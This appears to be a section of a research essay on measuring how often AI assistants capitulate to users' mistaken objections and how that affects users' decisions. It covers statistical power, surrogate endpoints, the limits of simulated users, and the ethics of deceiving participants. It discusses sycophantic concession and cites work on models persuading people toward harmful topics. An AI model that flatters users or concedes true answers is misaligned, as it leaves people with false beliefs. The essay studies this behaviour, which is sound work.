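### Ten models are a small sample

In the second study, researchers measure each model's flip rate with the usual scripts and have a random group of people use that model on the same questions. They then correlate the flip rates with the share of each model's users who decide wrongly. Each model is one data point, however many people use it.

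With ten models, the smallest correlation that reaches the 5% level is:

r = 2.306 / √(2.306² + 10 − 2) ≈ 0.63

The 2.306 is the standard cut-off from the t-distribution for ten points. A correlation of 0.5 could be useful to a laboratory, but with ten models we couldn't distinguish it from chance. We would learn little even from a correlation of 0.63, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.90. With 30 models, the cut-off for the correlation falls to 0.36.

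Adding participants helps only up to a point. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, about 40% of users decide wrongly on average, and each model's true rate typically differs from that average by 2 percentage points. Random error in the measured rates would then make the correlation look weaker than 0.8.

| People per model | Correlation the study would typically find |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 0.51 |
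| 1,600 | about 0.68 |
| 10,000 | about 0.78 |

With 400 people per model, the typical result falls short of 0.63. With 1,600 it just passes, but that requires 16,000 participants for ten models. This is large but not absurd, given that Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101. Beyond that, adding models would help more than adding people.

Ten models may also provide fewer than ten independent data points. If four of them come from one company and share much of their training, they may resemble each other in ways unrelated to their flip rates. A better design compares each model before and after training against capitulation, and tests whether larger falls in the flip rate go with larger falls in users' errors. This is closer to how medical researchers compare trials and to the decision a laboratory has to make.

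Weir and Taylor describe the rule used by IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates medical treatments. IQWiG regards a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its correlation with the outcome it stands in for is at least 0.85. A study of ten models would have to find a correlation of about 0.96 to meet that standard. The standard is probably too strict for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on a correlation from only ten models.

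A more practical figure for a laboratory is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts some improvement in the outcome. For example, a model's flip rate might have to fall by 15 points before the laboratory can be confident that fewer users will make wrong decisions. Smaller reductions might still help, but the laboratory would have to test their effect on people.

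Any such result could also go out of date. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. They suggest that better treatments after the disease worsened may have weakened the link. A flip rate could similarly become a weaker guide to users' decisions if users become quicker to check an assistant's answers.

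### Can simulated users replace people?

A laboratory would save a great deal of money if language models could replace human participants, and some evidence is encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments, with correlations of roughly 0.85 to 0.94 between the predicted and measured effects. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes another test, in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing.

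However, a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. A simulator that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. The survey experiments also didn't require the model to hold a false belief and defend it in conversation, as a simulated mistaken user must.

Huang found that a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna did not push back the way real users do. Among real WildChat users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% after it endorsed their position. The simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of challenges that an AI judge considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered wrong. In 10 of 20 conversations where the simulator disputed an endorsement, it was correcting the claim it was supposed to believe,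 which none of the real users did.

Showing the simulator examples of real users' replies didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges more like people do, but they pushed back too often, after 50% and 43% of challenges, compared with 21% for the real users in the same conversations. So the choice of simulator could change a study's result.

The most relevant test looked at changes of belief. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six language models then tried to predict each person's final view. When the models knew the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic bias, but their typical error was between 0.64 and 0.82 points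 on a five-point scale. Without the starting view, all six failed. Knowing traits such as people's age and personality didn't consistently help.

The models' answers also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. This is a serious flaw for measuring capitulation, because the benefit of a firm reply depends on how many mistaken users it persuades. A simulator whose answers change too easily could make firm replies look more useful than they are.

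Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in 1,000 real conversations. The simulated users generally gave much more positive feedback and volunteered more information about themselves. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while simulators built by prompting ordinary models wrote about 300 to 2,100. A model trained on real users' messages came closer.

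Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers both understated and overstated how often a customer-service assistant succeeded with people. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, but only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The gap between simulated and human results was larger for speakers of African American English (20.3 points on average) than for speakers of standard American English (11.7). A laboratory using simulated users could therefore miss harm that falls mainly on one group.

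Simulated users are good for rehearsing the experiment, for instance to check that the assistant meant to concede does so. They can't replace human participants until someone has run the study with people and shown that the simulation gives the same result.

### Transcripts and logs

Researchers could also show people a recorded conversation and ask what they would believe. Everyone would then see the same objection and the same reply, so nobody would drop out by staying silent. But readers haven't defended the answer, and earlier results suggest that this could make the estimated effect too large or too small. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic replies affected how right people felt about twice as much when they imagined a quarrel as when they discussed their own in a live chat. In Jones's third experiment, a single line of wrong advice changed far fewer answers than a conversation did.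 Transcripts are better for comparing wordings of a concession than for estimating its effect.

Logs can't show the effect of a concession either, but unlike the experiment, they can show how often people object in ordinary use and on which topics. A laboratory needs this information to work out how many users a given capitulation effect would harm.

The easiest worthwhile improvement may be to add questions to tests that AI companies already run. Manyara and colleagues recommend that trials using a surrogate also consider collecting data on the outcome it stands in for, partly so others can later check the surrogate. In an A/B test, a company could ask a small sample of users in each group what they concluded and whether they acted on it. The company wouldn't have to deliberately make an assistant capitulate, and each release would add another pair of models to the comparison.

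### Misleading people on purpose

The main experiment requires deliberate deception, since some participants will get a false answer from an assistant that the researchers have instructed to give it. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) cite the ethics and cost of human experiments as reasons to measure only what a model attempts. That is clearly sensible for their study, which tested whether models would argue for things like joining a terrorist group. An experiment about oven temperatures or the length of a river carries far less risk, and counting a model's attempts doesn't measure how many users it misleads.

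Akbulut and colleagues show how to study riskier subjects. They write that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they invented the investment funds and food supplements that participants had to choose between. This meant that no one could buy the wrong one after the experiment. Afterwards, every participant watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they had understood it.

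Invented products work well for testing users, who start without an answer of their own, but not for mistaken users, who must already hold a false belief about the subject. Researchers need real questions for mistaken users, and they should choose ones where an error does little harm, such as the lengths of rivers. They should avoid drug doses, symptoms and actual investments, even though results would matter most there. It would remain uncertain whether findings about river lengths apply to medicines.

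The risks also differ between groups. A mistaken user whose assistant concedes keeps their error until the debriefing corrects it, so they may end up better off than if they had never taken part. A user who is right but whose assistant holds firmly to a wrong answer can lose a true belief because of the experiment. Researchers should keep that group no larger than the calculation requires.

The delayed retest creates the hardest conflict. If the researchers correct every error on the first day, they can't measure whether the errors would have lasted. If they wait two weeks, some people will believe something false in the meantime, and those who never come back will miss the debriefing. A reasonable compromise is to delay the correction only for the most trivial questions, tell people beforehand that the assistant may make mistakes and that full answers will come later, and send the answers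 to everyone, including those who skip the retest. The researchers should then ask the questions once more, because people may read a correction without believing it.

Nobody should lose money because the researchers misled them, so every participant should receive the full bonus whatever they staked. The researchers should tell them this only at the end, since people who know their money is safe have less reason to be careful.
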